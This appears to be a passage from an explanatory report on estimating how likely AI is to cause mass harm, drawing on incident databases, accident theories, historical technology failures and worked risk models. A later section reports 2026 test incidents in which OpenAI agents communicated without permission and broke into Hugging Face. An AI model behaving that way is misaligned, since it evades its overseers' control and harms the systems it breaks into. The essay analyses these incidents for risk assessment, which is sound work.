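The incidents that most clearly passed the markers of 50 casualties or $1 billion happened before late 2022. The airliner crash in the MIT tracker is the Boeing 737 MAX disaster of October 2018, which killed 189 people after automated flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Robodebt's unlawful demands came to well over US$1 billion, and the scheme ended in 2019. In both cases the software followed fixed rules, so they provide little evidence about trained models. Allmendinger and colleagues' sources for the bear repellent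 accident mention 30 workers treated on the spot in addition to those in hospital. More than 50 people were therefore hurt, but only one was in critical condition, so the accident wouldn't count as 50 serious injuries.

Of the recorded cases described here, none since late 2022 clearly crosses either marker in a single event. Williams and Scurrell mention a 2024 fraud in which a finance employee transferred $25 million, a fortieth of $1 billion, after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. Cloudflare's November 2025 outage may have cost its customers more, but the company's post-mortem gives no figure for their losses.

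Grok's sexualised images of real people probably amount to mass harm through loss of rights. Williams and Scurrell also list an allegation from November 2023 that an insurer used a predictive algorithm to systematically deny care to elderly patients, which would be a second event if a court upheld it and many patients were affected. An assessor who counts loss of rights therefore can't start from zero events in four years. With one event, the best single estimate is 0.25 a year, and the one-sided 95% bounds are about 0.013 and 1.2, so the data hardly narrow the rate down.

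A repeated fault could also cross a threshold even if no single event does. If the same fault in driver-assistance software caused 51 deaths in separate crashes, that would be mass harm too. But databases list these crashes one at a time, so somebody would have to connect the entries to recognise it.

### From small incidents to large ones

Because there are so few large events, one option is to estimate their rate from the many small ones. Insurers do this for some natural disasters, where long records show how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. The estimate is only as good as our knowledge of the shape of the distribution's "tail", which consists of the rarest and largest events.

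Suppose 1,000 incidents each harmed at least one person, and the number that harmed at least x people is 1,000 × x^(−a). The exponent a determines how quickly incidents become rarer as the number of people harmed grows. If a is 0.75, we should expect about 178 incidents that harm ten or more people and one that harms 10,000 or more. If a is 1.25, the expected numbers are about 56 and 0.01, which are about a third and a hundredth as large.

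The databases aren't enough to determine the exponent, because they miss both small and large incidents. Journalists ignore many small incidents, which makes large ones look more common than they are, but harm spread thinly over many people also goes unrecorded, which has the opposite effect. Many entries don't give the number of people harmed.

Even a well-measured exponent might not apply to disasters, because large failures can have different causes from small ones. In the example of hospitals with a shared drug database, a century of small failures at single hospitals wouldn't reveal how likely the database was to fail.

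### Little severe harm, or little record of it

The databases contain thousands of incidents but hardly any disasters. One explanation is that the harm has mostly been local or reversible, even though roughly a billion people have used these systems and reporters have looked hard for failures. A more pessimistic explanation is that severe harm has happened but isn't in the databases.

If few disasters involving sudden deaths in one place have been recorded, probably few have happened. A failure that killed 50 people in a hospital or on a motorway would make the news, at least in a country with a free press, although investigators might take a while to discover that AI was involved. The lack of recorded disasters is much weaker evidence when the harm is wrongful decisions or deaths spread thinly across many users. Michigan's false fraud findings, for example, went on for nearly two years.

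Better statistics on use would help decide between the readings. Developers know roughly how many conversations and agent tasks their systems handle, and could publish the totals by type of use. Researchers could also compare deaths and hospital admissions among otherwise similar people who do and don't rely on a chatbot for medical advice. They would need a very large sample, and would have to adjust carefully for the possibility that people who turn to a chatbot may already be in worse health.

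Epidemiologists estimate how many cases are missing from all their records by measuring the overlap between two sources. Suppose a news-based database contains 300 incidents in a country, an insurer's claims files contain 200, and 20 appear in both. The database contains a tenth of the insurer's cases. If it also contains a tenth of all cases, the true total is about 3,000. The two sources must be independent, so this method would not work with the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. Both depend on the news, so they would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

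The most direct evidence on loss of rights would come from checking decisions that nobody has complained about. A benefits agency could reopen and fully investigate 1,000 randomly chosen refusals. If all of them were correct, the true error rate would probably be below 0.3%. If 100 were wrong and the agency had refused 200,000 people, about 20,000 of them would have lost money they were entitled to, even if no database had recorded any of these cases.

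## Drawing lessons from other complex technologies

Because AI has so few recorded disasters, people often judge its risks by comparing it with technologies that have longer and worse records, such as nuclear power, aviation and ordinary software. Such a comparison is useful only if the earlier accidents had causes that an AI system could share. Researchers disagree about what causes accidents in complex systems, and three theories have shaped the debate.

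### Three theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. As Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, four things failed there. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a new safety device. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of these failures, but the failures interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, the operators made matters worse by following their training, and more than half of the reactor's core melted.

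Perrow classifies systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that people can't easily foresee or observe, for example because two safety devices share a power supply. They are linear when people can follow the effects of a failure, as on an assembly line. Coupling is tight when steps can't wait, must happen in a fixed order and leave little slack. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another lecturer can step in for one who is ill. A dam is tightly coupled but linear.

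Perrow argues that some accidents are unavoidable in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. He calls them "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are very rare. Extra safeguards may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Managers also face a dilemma, because failures that spread fast call for central control, but only the people closest to the machinery can make sense of an unexpected one.

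Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, asked instead why some organisations do dangerous work with so few accidents. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which they called high-reliability organisations. People there look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. These organisations seem to escape Perrow's dilemma, because shared training and goals keep people coordinated while individuals make decisions on the spot.

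But the researchers chose these organisations for their good records, so they couldn't show that the practices had caused the records. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) adds that the organisations understood their technology almost completely, changed it slowly and had few goals that competed with safety. An aircraft carrier can cancel training flights in bad weather, but most companies have products to sell and deadlines to meet. Hospitals have tried to copy the practices, but *High reliability organising in healthcare* (Myers and Sutcliffe) finds that most attempts have been superficial and isolated.

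Holding AI capability fixed would remove one of these obstacles. If operators kept the same model for ten years, they would have time to learn how it behaves, as carrier crews do with their aircraft. At present, a model may be replaced before anyone knows it that well.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats safety as a matter of controlling the whole system, including its managers and regulators. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but a system made entirely of reliable parts can still be unsafe. In 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent, which produced a brief false signal, as expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The lander crashed even though its legs, engines and software all worked as specified.

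An analyst who uses Leveson's method starts with the losses to prevent, writes rules that would prevent them, and checks who enforces each rule and whether they have the information to do it. In the hypothetical benefits office, one rule might be that no eligible household loses its payment. The caseworker who approves the assistant's decisions is supposed to enforce it, but can't if the screen shows only the word "ineligible" and a button. A display showing that refusals had jumped from 200 to 3,000 in a month would give the caseworker a reason to stop approving them, whether the cause was a wrong income limit or a misread payslip.

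*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies the method to AI systems, states that no technique of this kind is guaranteed to find every hazard. The method also doesn't produce a probability, so it is more useful for designing a system than for estimating how often one will fail.

Leveson and colleagues also compare Perrow's theory with the accident record, which it fits poorly. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in the complex, tightly coupled part of Perrow's chart, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Oil refineries, chemical plants and mines have worse records, although manufacturing and mining rank lower on the chart. Perrow admitted that he might have based some of the placements on a rough idea of how often each kind of system had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

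How tightly a system is coupled is also partly a choice. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake before two planes collide. AI operators can often build in a delay for the same purpose.

The two theories may disagree partly because high-reliability research looks at organisations while they are running safely, and Perrow's theory looks at how that period ends. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an earlier attempt to reconcile them. In that account, a well-run organisation slowly drifts away from its written procedures as people find quicker ways to work. Nothing goes wrong until an emergency requires them to coordinate closely again, and by then they have forgotten how.

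### Where AI systems fall on Perrow's chart

AI systems don't all belong in one place on the chart, because the same model can be part of very different systems.

| Deployment | Interactions | Coupling | Failure to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | Linear: a request, a draft, a reader | Loose: the draft can wait | One bad document that nobody checked |
| Benefits decision system | Mostly linear: papers, a rule, a payment | Loose for the agency, tight for claimants | The same mistake in thousands of cases |
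| Agents running a cloud service | Complex: shared credentials, feedback between agents | Tight: changes take effect in seconds | Small failures that combine into an outage or lost data |

The drafting assistant is the safest of these as long as somebody reads the drafts. If its user starts sending them unread, the system becomes more tightly coupled even though the software hasn't changed.

The benefits system is harder to place on Perrow's chart because the agency can pay a month late and lose nothing, but a family whose rent is due on Friday can't wait. A wrong income limit in this system would be what Perrow calls a component failure, which is preventable and much more common than a normal accident. Robodebt was a failure of this kind. The chart shows where normal accidents are likely, so an assessor who used it to find the largest harms would look at the wrong systems.

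Only the cloud agents are clearly both complex and tightly coupled. One agent might restart a server that looks idle, while another treats the restart as an attack and revokes the credentials that a third needs to restore a backup. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) calls such groups "two-layered black boxes", because people can't see clearly into the individual agents or their interactions. The operator can still loosen the coupling, for instance with a delay like Railway's before deletions become permanent.

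Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, classified all AI of the time as complex but loosely coupled. They considered it loosely coupled because few systems connected models to one another, and they expected the coupling to tighten, as it since has with AI agents. They called AI complex because nobody can fully explain how a large network reaches its output. That matters less when the output is a draft letter, because the network then has few ways to affect anything else.

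Bianchi and colleagues also add two properties to Perrow's chart. The first is incompleteness, meaning that AI systems work only up to a certain level of accuracy, while we expect a power plant to simply work. The second is availability, since almost anyone can run a model but few organisations can build a reactor. Availability makes rare accidents more common overall. If one copy of a system would have a serious accident once in 10,000 years, 10,000 operators running it independently would have about one a year between them.

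They conclude that a normal accident involving AI is "only a matter of time". That is probably true, but it isn't much help without an estimate of how often such accidents happen, since it would be true even if one were expected only once in 10,000 years. Their main example of a catastrophe that followed Perrow's pattern is Chernobyl, but Perrow doesn't count it as a normal accident. He attributes it, along with the Challenger explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, to large and avoidable mistakes.

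### Hazards that people already knew about

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that most accidents described as unforeseeable were not. In the disasters they examine, people usually knew about the danger beforehand, but money, deadlines or office politics kept them from acting on it. They think the same is true of AI companies, which rush out products, treat good test scores as proof of safety, and expect a person "in the loop" to take the blame.

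A software failure in the 1991 Gulf War fits this description well. A Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A software fault made the Patriot's tracking less accurate the longer its computer ran. According to *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but didn't make it a priority because they doubted anyone would run the computer that long without a restart. Neither Perrow's theory nor high-reliability research explains this accident well, because the fault was simple and a better safety culture among the soldiers wouldn't have fixed the code.

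Some of the AI cases also fit this pattern. Government lawyers questioned the legality of Robodebt's income averaging before the scheme began, and "nudify" apps existed for years before X let Grok edit strangers' photographs.

But hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have 20 known hazards that they haven't fixed, and one of them has a disaster. Investigators find an ignored memo there, but they never look at the other 999 organisations, which have similar memos. Perrow makes the same complaint about accident investigations, which blame whatever conditions they find without checking plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

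The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Perrow agrees that most disasters are avoidable, and Kroll and colleagues agree that parts which work correctly can combine to cause harm. It makes sense for someone judging an AI system to start with the operator's list of known problems, because fixing those doesn't require anyone to foresee unpredictable failures.

### Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX

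Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a software-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Earlier machines had physical interlocks that blocked a dangerous beam, but the manufacturer left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. In its safety analysis, the manufacturer put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. Kroll and colleagues attribute the repeated accidents to overconfidence in the design, which led people to discount reports of harm.

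An earlier model, the Therac-20, also had one of the software faults, but its interlocks kept the fault from hurting anyone. An AI system's good record can be misleading in the same way. If caseworkers have been quietly correcting an AI benefits assistant's mistakes for two years, the agency may see two years without complaints and decide that it no longer needs the caseworkers.

The comparison with the Therac-25 is weaker when it comes to repair. Engineers could find and correct the faulty lines in its code, but a language model that misreads payslips has no such lines. The case also isn't evidence about how far an AI failure could spread, because only 11 machines were in use and each could treat one patient at a time.

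The 737 MAX involved a change of context. Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design and added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions to make the plane handle like earlier 737s. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing cited the good performance of a similar system on a military tanker as evidence of safety, although the two systems differed in important ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data then led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

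Operators do something similar when they take a model that worked well as a chatbot and connect it to a payment system. The old test results are still accurate, but they apply to a system that could only produce text.

Oversight also failed. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers, according to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026). After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix.

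Regulators grounded every 737 MAX within days of the second crash, but nobody could withdraw every copy of an open-weight model. The plane's MCAS software also followed fixed rules, so the crashes are weak evidence about trained models.

### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, switched on new trading software. A technician had installed it on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new software reused the setting that turned that function on. In 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue within days.

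The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that an internal system at Knight had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before trading opened. Knight had not set these up as alarms, and its staff did not act on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which increased the losses.

Knight's failure is closely comparable to what could go wrong with AI agents that can spend money or change a live system. Its software was misconfigured and acted faster than people could diagnose the fault, so a limit that stopped trading automatically would have helped far more than a quicker engineer. But most of the money Knight lost went to other traders, and its customers kept their savings. If a benefits agency's agents made a mistake at the same speed, the people harmed would have much less to fall back on. The case also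 doesn't show how often such failures happen. Trading firms update their software all the time, and very few fail as a result.

CrowdStrike's failure was slower to repair. On July 19, 2024, the security company sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. CrowdStrike's software runs at the core of the operating system, so when it crashed, the whole computer did too. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed. Many couldn't start up to receive a correction, so people had to repair them by hand. At 15 minutes a machine, repairing all 8.5 million this way would take more than two million hours.

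Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of Windows computers, so Kroll and colleagues overstate its reach when they describe the machines as "a large fraction of the world's computers". The outage was so disruptive because airlines, hospitals and banks used CrowdStrike heavily.

An AI developer that updates every customer at once risks the same kind of common-cause failure, although the faulty file wasn't a trained model. Repairs would probably be quicker, as they were with GPT-4o, but people could take much longer to notice a subtle fault than a crashed computer.

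### The Morris worm and September 11

On November 2, 1988, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Morris released a program intended to measure the size of the early internet. A mistake in the code made it copy itself far too often, and within hours it had overwhelmed about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the network. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes how researchers at several universities took the program apart overnight. The network recovered largely because these few researchers happened to have each other's phone numbers.

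The accident led to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, which still coordinates responses to security problems. CERT took shape slowly. The announcement came five weeks after the worm, and the first team had four part-time workers, some with no security background. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, much of the world still had no such team. The main difficulty was getting organisations that didn't know one another to share information.

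The Morris worm is good evidence that an accident can lead people to create an institution, but not that accidents usually do. About eight months after the Bhopal leak, a West Virginia plant owned by the same company had a similar accident. Perrow notes that inspectors had recently declared that plant very safe. The worm was also easier to study than a group of AI agents would be, because every copy ran the same short program, whereas two agents with the same model and instructions can behave differently.

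The attacks of September 11, 2001 clearly show that a technology can become much more dangerous without changing. The hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people with aircraft that had been in service for years and had gained no new abilities. They used the planes as weapons and took advantage of security procedures based on the assumption that hijackers would land and make demands.

The defence changed quickly too. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by phone what had happened to the others, and fought back little more than an hour after the first impact. Airlines later fitted stronger cockpit doors to keep hijackers out, but these made it easier for a pilot to misuse the plane. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out the captain, then crashed the plane, killing 150 people.

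The September 11 attacks don't show that AI misuse is likely to follow the same course. They needed 19 people who were prepared to die, several of whom had spent months learning to fly. Someone misusing a model can easily try again after each failure, which makes attempts more likely, but most attempts will do far less harm than a crashing airliner. The attacks also weren't wholly unforeseen. In 1994, hijackers of an Air France flight were thought to be planning to crash it in Paris.

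### What is different about AI

AI systems spread and change faster than most of these technologies. Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 of its 737 MAX aircraft when regulators grounded them, whereas the GPT-4o update reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days and lasted less than a week. This suggests that AI failures will often affect many people but end quickly, unless nobody notices them or the model has open weights.

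AI also has a much broader range of uses. An airliner's designers know it will carry passengers between airports and can test it for that. A general-purpose model may help with a tax return, a love letter and a hospital's medicine order within the same second. An assessor can still analyse one use thoroughly, but should be suspicious of any claim that a model is safe in general.

Engineers have decades of records on how often a valve sticks or an engine fails in flight. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an agent deletes the wrong file, and any figure would soon be out of date because developers keep replacing the models. Some software companies have become very reliable without such records. Kroll and colleagues point to "site reliability engineering", in which managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have and delay new features if it exceeds that limit. This works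 for downtime because a company loses money when its service is down, but managers have less reason to keep to such a limit when the people harmed aren't customers.

Finally, AI can often cause physical harm only through another system. If a model recommends a fatal dose, a pharmacy still has to supply it and somebody has to give it, and either may catch the mistake. Perrow's work on chemical plants suggests how much such conditions matter. He cites a US government count of 17 releases from American plants in 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal, but each time the wind, the population or something else was different from Bhopal.

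Even after seventeen lucky escapes, the chance that the next such release becomes a catastrophe could be as high as 16%, by the method used earlier for clean test results. Some AI systems also lack this kind of protective layer. Driverless cars can hit people directly, and a benefits system can take away someone's income with a letter.

### A cheap warning or a bad habit

Observers disagree about the lessons of the 2026 agent incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The Foundation for American Innovation compares them to the Morris worm and regards them as a warning that did limited damage. The agents belonged to a company that could explain what had happened, but criminals who release similar agents on purpose won't publish a report afterwards. On this view, the right response is to build something like CERT for AI agents now rather than ban the experiments.

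Barkett and colleagues see signs of the "normalisation of deviance", a habit that has come before other disasters. People break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and the violation gradually becomes normal practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from the Challenger disaster of 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers argued that the seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

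The Challenger disaster happened on the 25th shuttle flight. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of completing the first 24 safely would still have been 38%. A run of safe flights like that is weak evidence about the risk of the next one, but people with a launch date to meet find it very persuasive.

Barkett and colleagues describe four conditions that let deviance become normal:

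- pressure to deliver, so that people who urge caution have to prove there is a danger;
- false confidence from past success;
- divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from people who could act on them;
- regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee.

They find all four in AI development but admit that their evidence is consistent with normalisation without proving it. A company that revises its safety policy after an incident may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. To tell these apart, they suggest checking whether the revisions follow new safety findings or a competitor's releases. This test is sensible, and researchers could already run it on the companies' published policies.

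The dispute extends to the word "rogue". *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects that it directs attention to the agents and away from the managers who decided how to run the tests. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) likewise holds OpenAI responsible for the conditions that made the break-in possible. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) looks for a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers, many of whom see the incidents as a crisis in getting models to pursue the goals people intend.

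The early response gives the optimists some support. In late September, Marcus complained that the Trump administration had opened no investigation. By early November, Nguyen and colleagues listed inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general. Singh reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised outside evaluators about as much access as their own employees have. But these inquiries will end, and the companies can withdraw their promises. CERT became useful because people kept working on it for years after the news stopped covering the worm.

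Both views may be right about different things. OpenAI's staff saw agents communicating without permission weeks before the break-in and let the tests continue, which looks a lot like deviance becoming normal. The break-in could still turn out to be a warning that prevents greater harm if the company now stops its tests at the first sign of such behaviour. We will know more when the behaviour next appears and stopping the tests would delay a product launch.

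### When a comparison deserves weight

Someone who meets a comparison between AI and another technology can ask four questions about it:

1. **Did the harm come about in the same way?** If the measure that would have prevented the old accident would do nothing for the AI system, the resemblance is probably superficial.
2. **Is the loss of the same kind?** Leveson and colleagues point out that comparing likelihoods makes sense only when we know "likelihood of what". A reactor's accident rate can't tell us how often an agency will wrongly stop people's benefits.
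3. **What happened to similar systems that had no disaster?** Without them, a case can show that something is possible, but not how often to expect it.
4. **Would the differences reverse the conclusion?** Quick repair, broad use, poor failure data and indirect physical effects can each make an old case look too frightening or too comforting.

Suppose a cloud company wants to let agents buy computing capacity without approval, and somebody brings up Knight Capital. As at Knight, fast automatic purchases could lose the company money. Agents are less predictable than Knight's software, which makes the warning stronger. But thousands of firms have automated their purchases without going bankrupt, so the company can't use the case to estimate how likely a ruinous mistake is. The case is still a good enough reason to set a spending limit that the agents can't change.

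## Estimating how likely mass harm is

Like AI assessors now, nuclear engineers in the early 1970s needed to estimate the probability of a disaster with almost no past examples to count. They broke the disaster into steps, estimated the chance of each step and combined the estimates, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw inspiration from the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which they describe as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees.

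An event tree starts from a fault and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could have produced it. The event tree is better for an operator who wants to know where its next faulty update might lead.

### A worked event tree

All the numbers in this example are invented. An operator makes 500 changes a year to its AI systems, such as new instructions, permissions or thresholds. Of these, 1% are faulty, and testing misses 10% of the faulty ones. Of the faults that pass testing, 5% reach everyone before monitoring catches them, and 10% of those cause severe harm.

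| Step | Share that gets this far | One operator, per year | 200 operators, per year | One operator with both checks weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made | | 500 | 100,000 | 500 |
| Faulty | 1% | 5 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Pass testing | 10% | 0.5 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Reach everyone | 5% | 0.025 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Cause severe harm | 10% | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Each of the 200 operators should expect a severe event once every 400 years, which would worry few managers, but the group as a whole should expect one every two years. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 39%.

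*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that two people can disagree about whether the same system is likely to cause harm because they have different events in mind. In this example, five changes in a million lead to severe harm. That risk sounds negligible for any one change, but a regulator responsible for all 200 operators has good reason to worry.

Doubling any one of the percentages doubles the result, so the importance of each depends on how far it could plausibly be from its assumed value. Monitoring has the most room to get worse, apart from the share of changes that are faulty, which is unlikely to rise anywhere near 100%. If monitoring failed completely, the share of faults reaching everyone would rise from 5% to 100%, and severe events would become 20 times as frequent. A complete failure of testing would make them ten times as frequent.

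The last number, the share of faults reaching everyone that cause severe harm, is the hardest to check. An operator can count its faulty changes and plant harmless faults to see how many its tests catch. But a fault reaches everyone only once in 40 years at a single operator, so no operator will learn this share from its own experience. If all 200 operators pooled their records, they would have about 50 cases after ten years.

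Errors in the four percentages also compound. If each percentage could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the result could still be wrong by a factor of about nine. The 200 operators might then have as few as one severe event in 18 years or as many as four or five a year. If an assessor is too optimistic about all four, the estimate could be 81 times too low.

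### When one cause weakens several steps

Suppose the same small team writes the operator's tests and sets its monitoring alarms, using the same sample of monthly payslips for both. A fault that affects people paid weekly could easily get past both. If each misses half of the faults, the operator's rate of severe events rises from 0.0025 to 0.125 a year, or one every eight years. The rate is 50 times higher because testing is five times worse and monitoring is ten times worse.

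A few operators with this weakness can account for most of the expected severe events. If four of the 200 have it, they can expect 0.5 severe events a year between them, slightly more than the other 196 combined. An assessor who inspected 20 operators at random would have about a two in three chance of missing all four.

The estimate can be badly wrong even if neither check performs worse than its average. Suppose an assessor measures testing and monitoring separately on the same set of planted faults, and finds that testing misses 10% and monitoring misses 5%. If the misses are independent, 0.5% of faults get past both checks. But if testing also misses every fault that monitoring misses, 5% get past both, and the rate of severe events is 0.025 a year instead of 0.0025.

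Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer when each one applies to the cases that got through the previous steps. The assessor should therefore measure how often monitoring catches faults that testing missed, which are few and probably unusual.

Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models of AI assume their estimates are independent, and they think this is rarely justified. They point out that an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Accounting for such links takes a lot of work, because a risk model with ten estimates has 45 pairs that might be related.

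The tree also leaves out any harm that doesn't begin with a faulty change. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has separate terms for the chance of a failure, the chance that it causes harm despite the controls, and the severity of the harm. It also allows for harm without any technical failure, through misuse or behaviour the designers intended. Grok's image editing did what users asked, so a tree that began with a malfunction would have missed the resulting harm. The worked example's 0.5 events a year would therefore underestimate the total risk even if every number in it were right.

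### Why misuse fits the method badly

An attacker can search for the weakest safeguard, so an attack is more likely to get through than an accidental fault. Suppose a system has 20 possible ways in, and each has an independent 5% chance of being open. An accidental fault that arrives by one of them at random has a 5% chance of getting through. A patient attacker who tries all 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one open.

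Attackers also learn from earlier attempts. They can change their method after a failure, and others copy methods that succeed. The number of attempts therefore depends on how well earlier ones went, but a simple event tree treats the number of attempts and the success rate as independent. Defenders adapt too, so last year's success rate may be too high or too low for this year.

Jackson and colleagues describe most existing risk models as snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed defence. Researchers could also model how attackers and defenders react to each other, but this would require many more uncertain estimates. They could instead replace their models often, though experts at the workshop behind the paper doubted that the field has enough resources to do so.

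The conditions for an attack can also change quickly, even when the models stay the same. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that the medium-term effect of advanced AI on systemic cyber risk depends on who can get the best tools, who has the computing power to run them, and what they stand to gain.

Attackers have become harder to sort into types. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined a year of real attacks for Anthropic and found patterns that challenge the usual practice of judging attackers by their technical sophistication or the range of techniques they use. This may be because a model can supply skills that an attacker lacks.

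An event tree can still help analyse misuse by showing which steps an attacker can't avoid, such as getting stolen money out of a bank. But the final probability it gives is much less trustworthy for misuse than for accidents.

### Attempts to apply the method to AI

The most detailed attempt so far covers cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each calculates:

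expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each quantity for attackers who made little or no use of AI. To estimate the chance of success, they divided an attack into steps from a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, then estimated the chance that each step would succeed if the one before it had. This avoids part of the independence problem. Estimators then judged how much each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking exercises of a given difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method.

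Nine cybersecurity experts made these judgements for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and only nine of the 43 people approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the judgements as five different experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the AI available in autumn 2025 than without AI. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase. The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The AI estimators' reasoning was that the tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. However, their ranges tended to be narrower than those in the original estimates, which removed some of the most expensive outcomes, so the fall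 may partly result from a flaw in the method.

The one scenario that both people and AI assessed gives a rough check on the AI estimates. Their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but AI estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. The resulting increase in risk could be more than ten times larger with the people's estimates than with the AI's. If the people were right, the other eight results are probably too low.

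Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They assumed that attackers could get round the AI's safeguards and that defenders would not improve their methods, and both assumptions push the estimates up. But their method may also miss rare attacks that cause enormous damage, which matter most for mass harm.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines the danger from self-spreading programs that damage data. Its risk model combines attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage that results. In a pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters estimated the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed AI had made the ability to develop elite attack code widely available. Under the same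 assumption, the total damage they expected from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

These results depend on an "if". To get an overall probability, an assessor would also need the chance that AI really does spread this ability so widely. Suppose the chance of a $10 billion worm is 3% without the change and 9% with it. If the change has a one in four chance of happening, the overall figure is 4.5%, half of what someone would get by quoting the 9% alone. (The survey's tripling is real, but these percentages are invented.)

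Other researchers describe the steps that lead to harm without giving exact probabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six kinds of catastrophe from the first hazard to the final harm. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework that puts risks into broad bands and requires assessors to record their assumptions. Both approaches avoid false precision, but they make it hard to tell whether a risk is large enough to justify an expensive safeguard.

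Nobody can yet check these models properly because the AI catastrophes they are meant to predict haven't happened, whereas an insurer can compare a flood model with flood records. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total damage but all predict that one safeguard will prevent more harm than another, an operator can still decide where to spend its money.

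### What the MIT study's percentages measure

Many people learn about probabilities of AI disaster from headlines, which can change their meaning. In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance, over five years, of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities" or causing mass harm that could kill millions, but the study it was based on measured something different.

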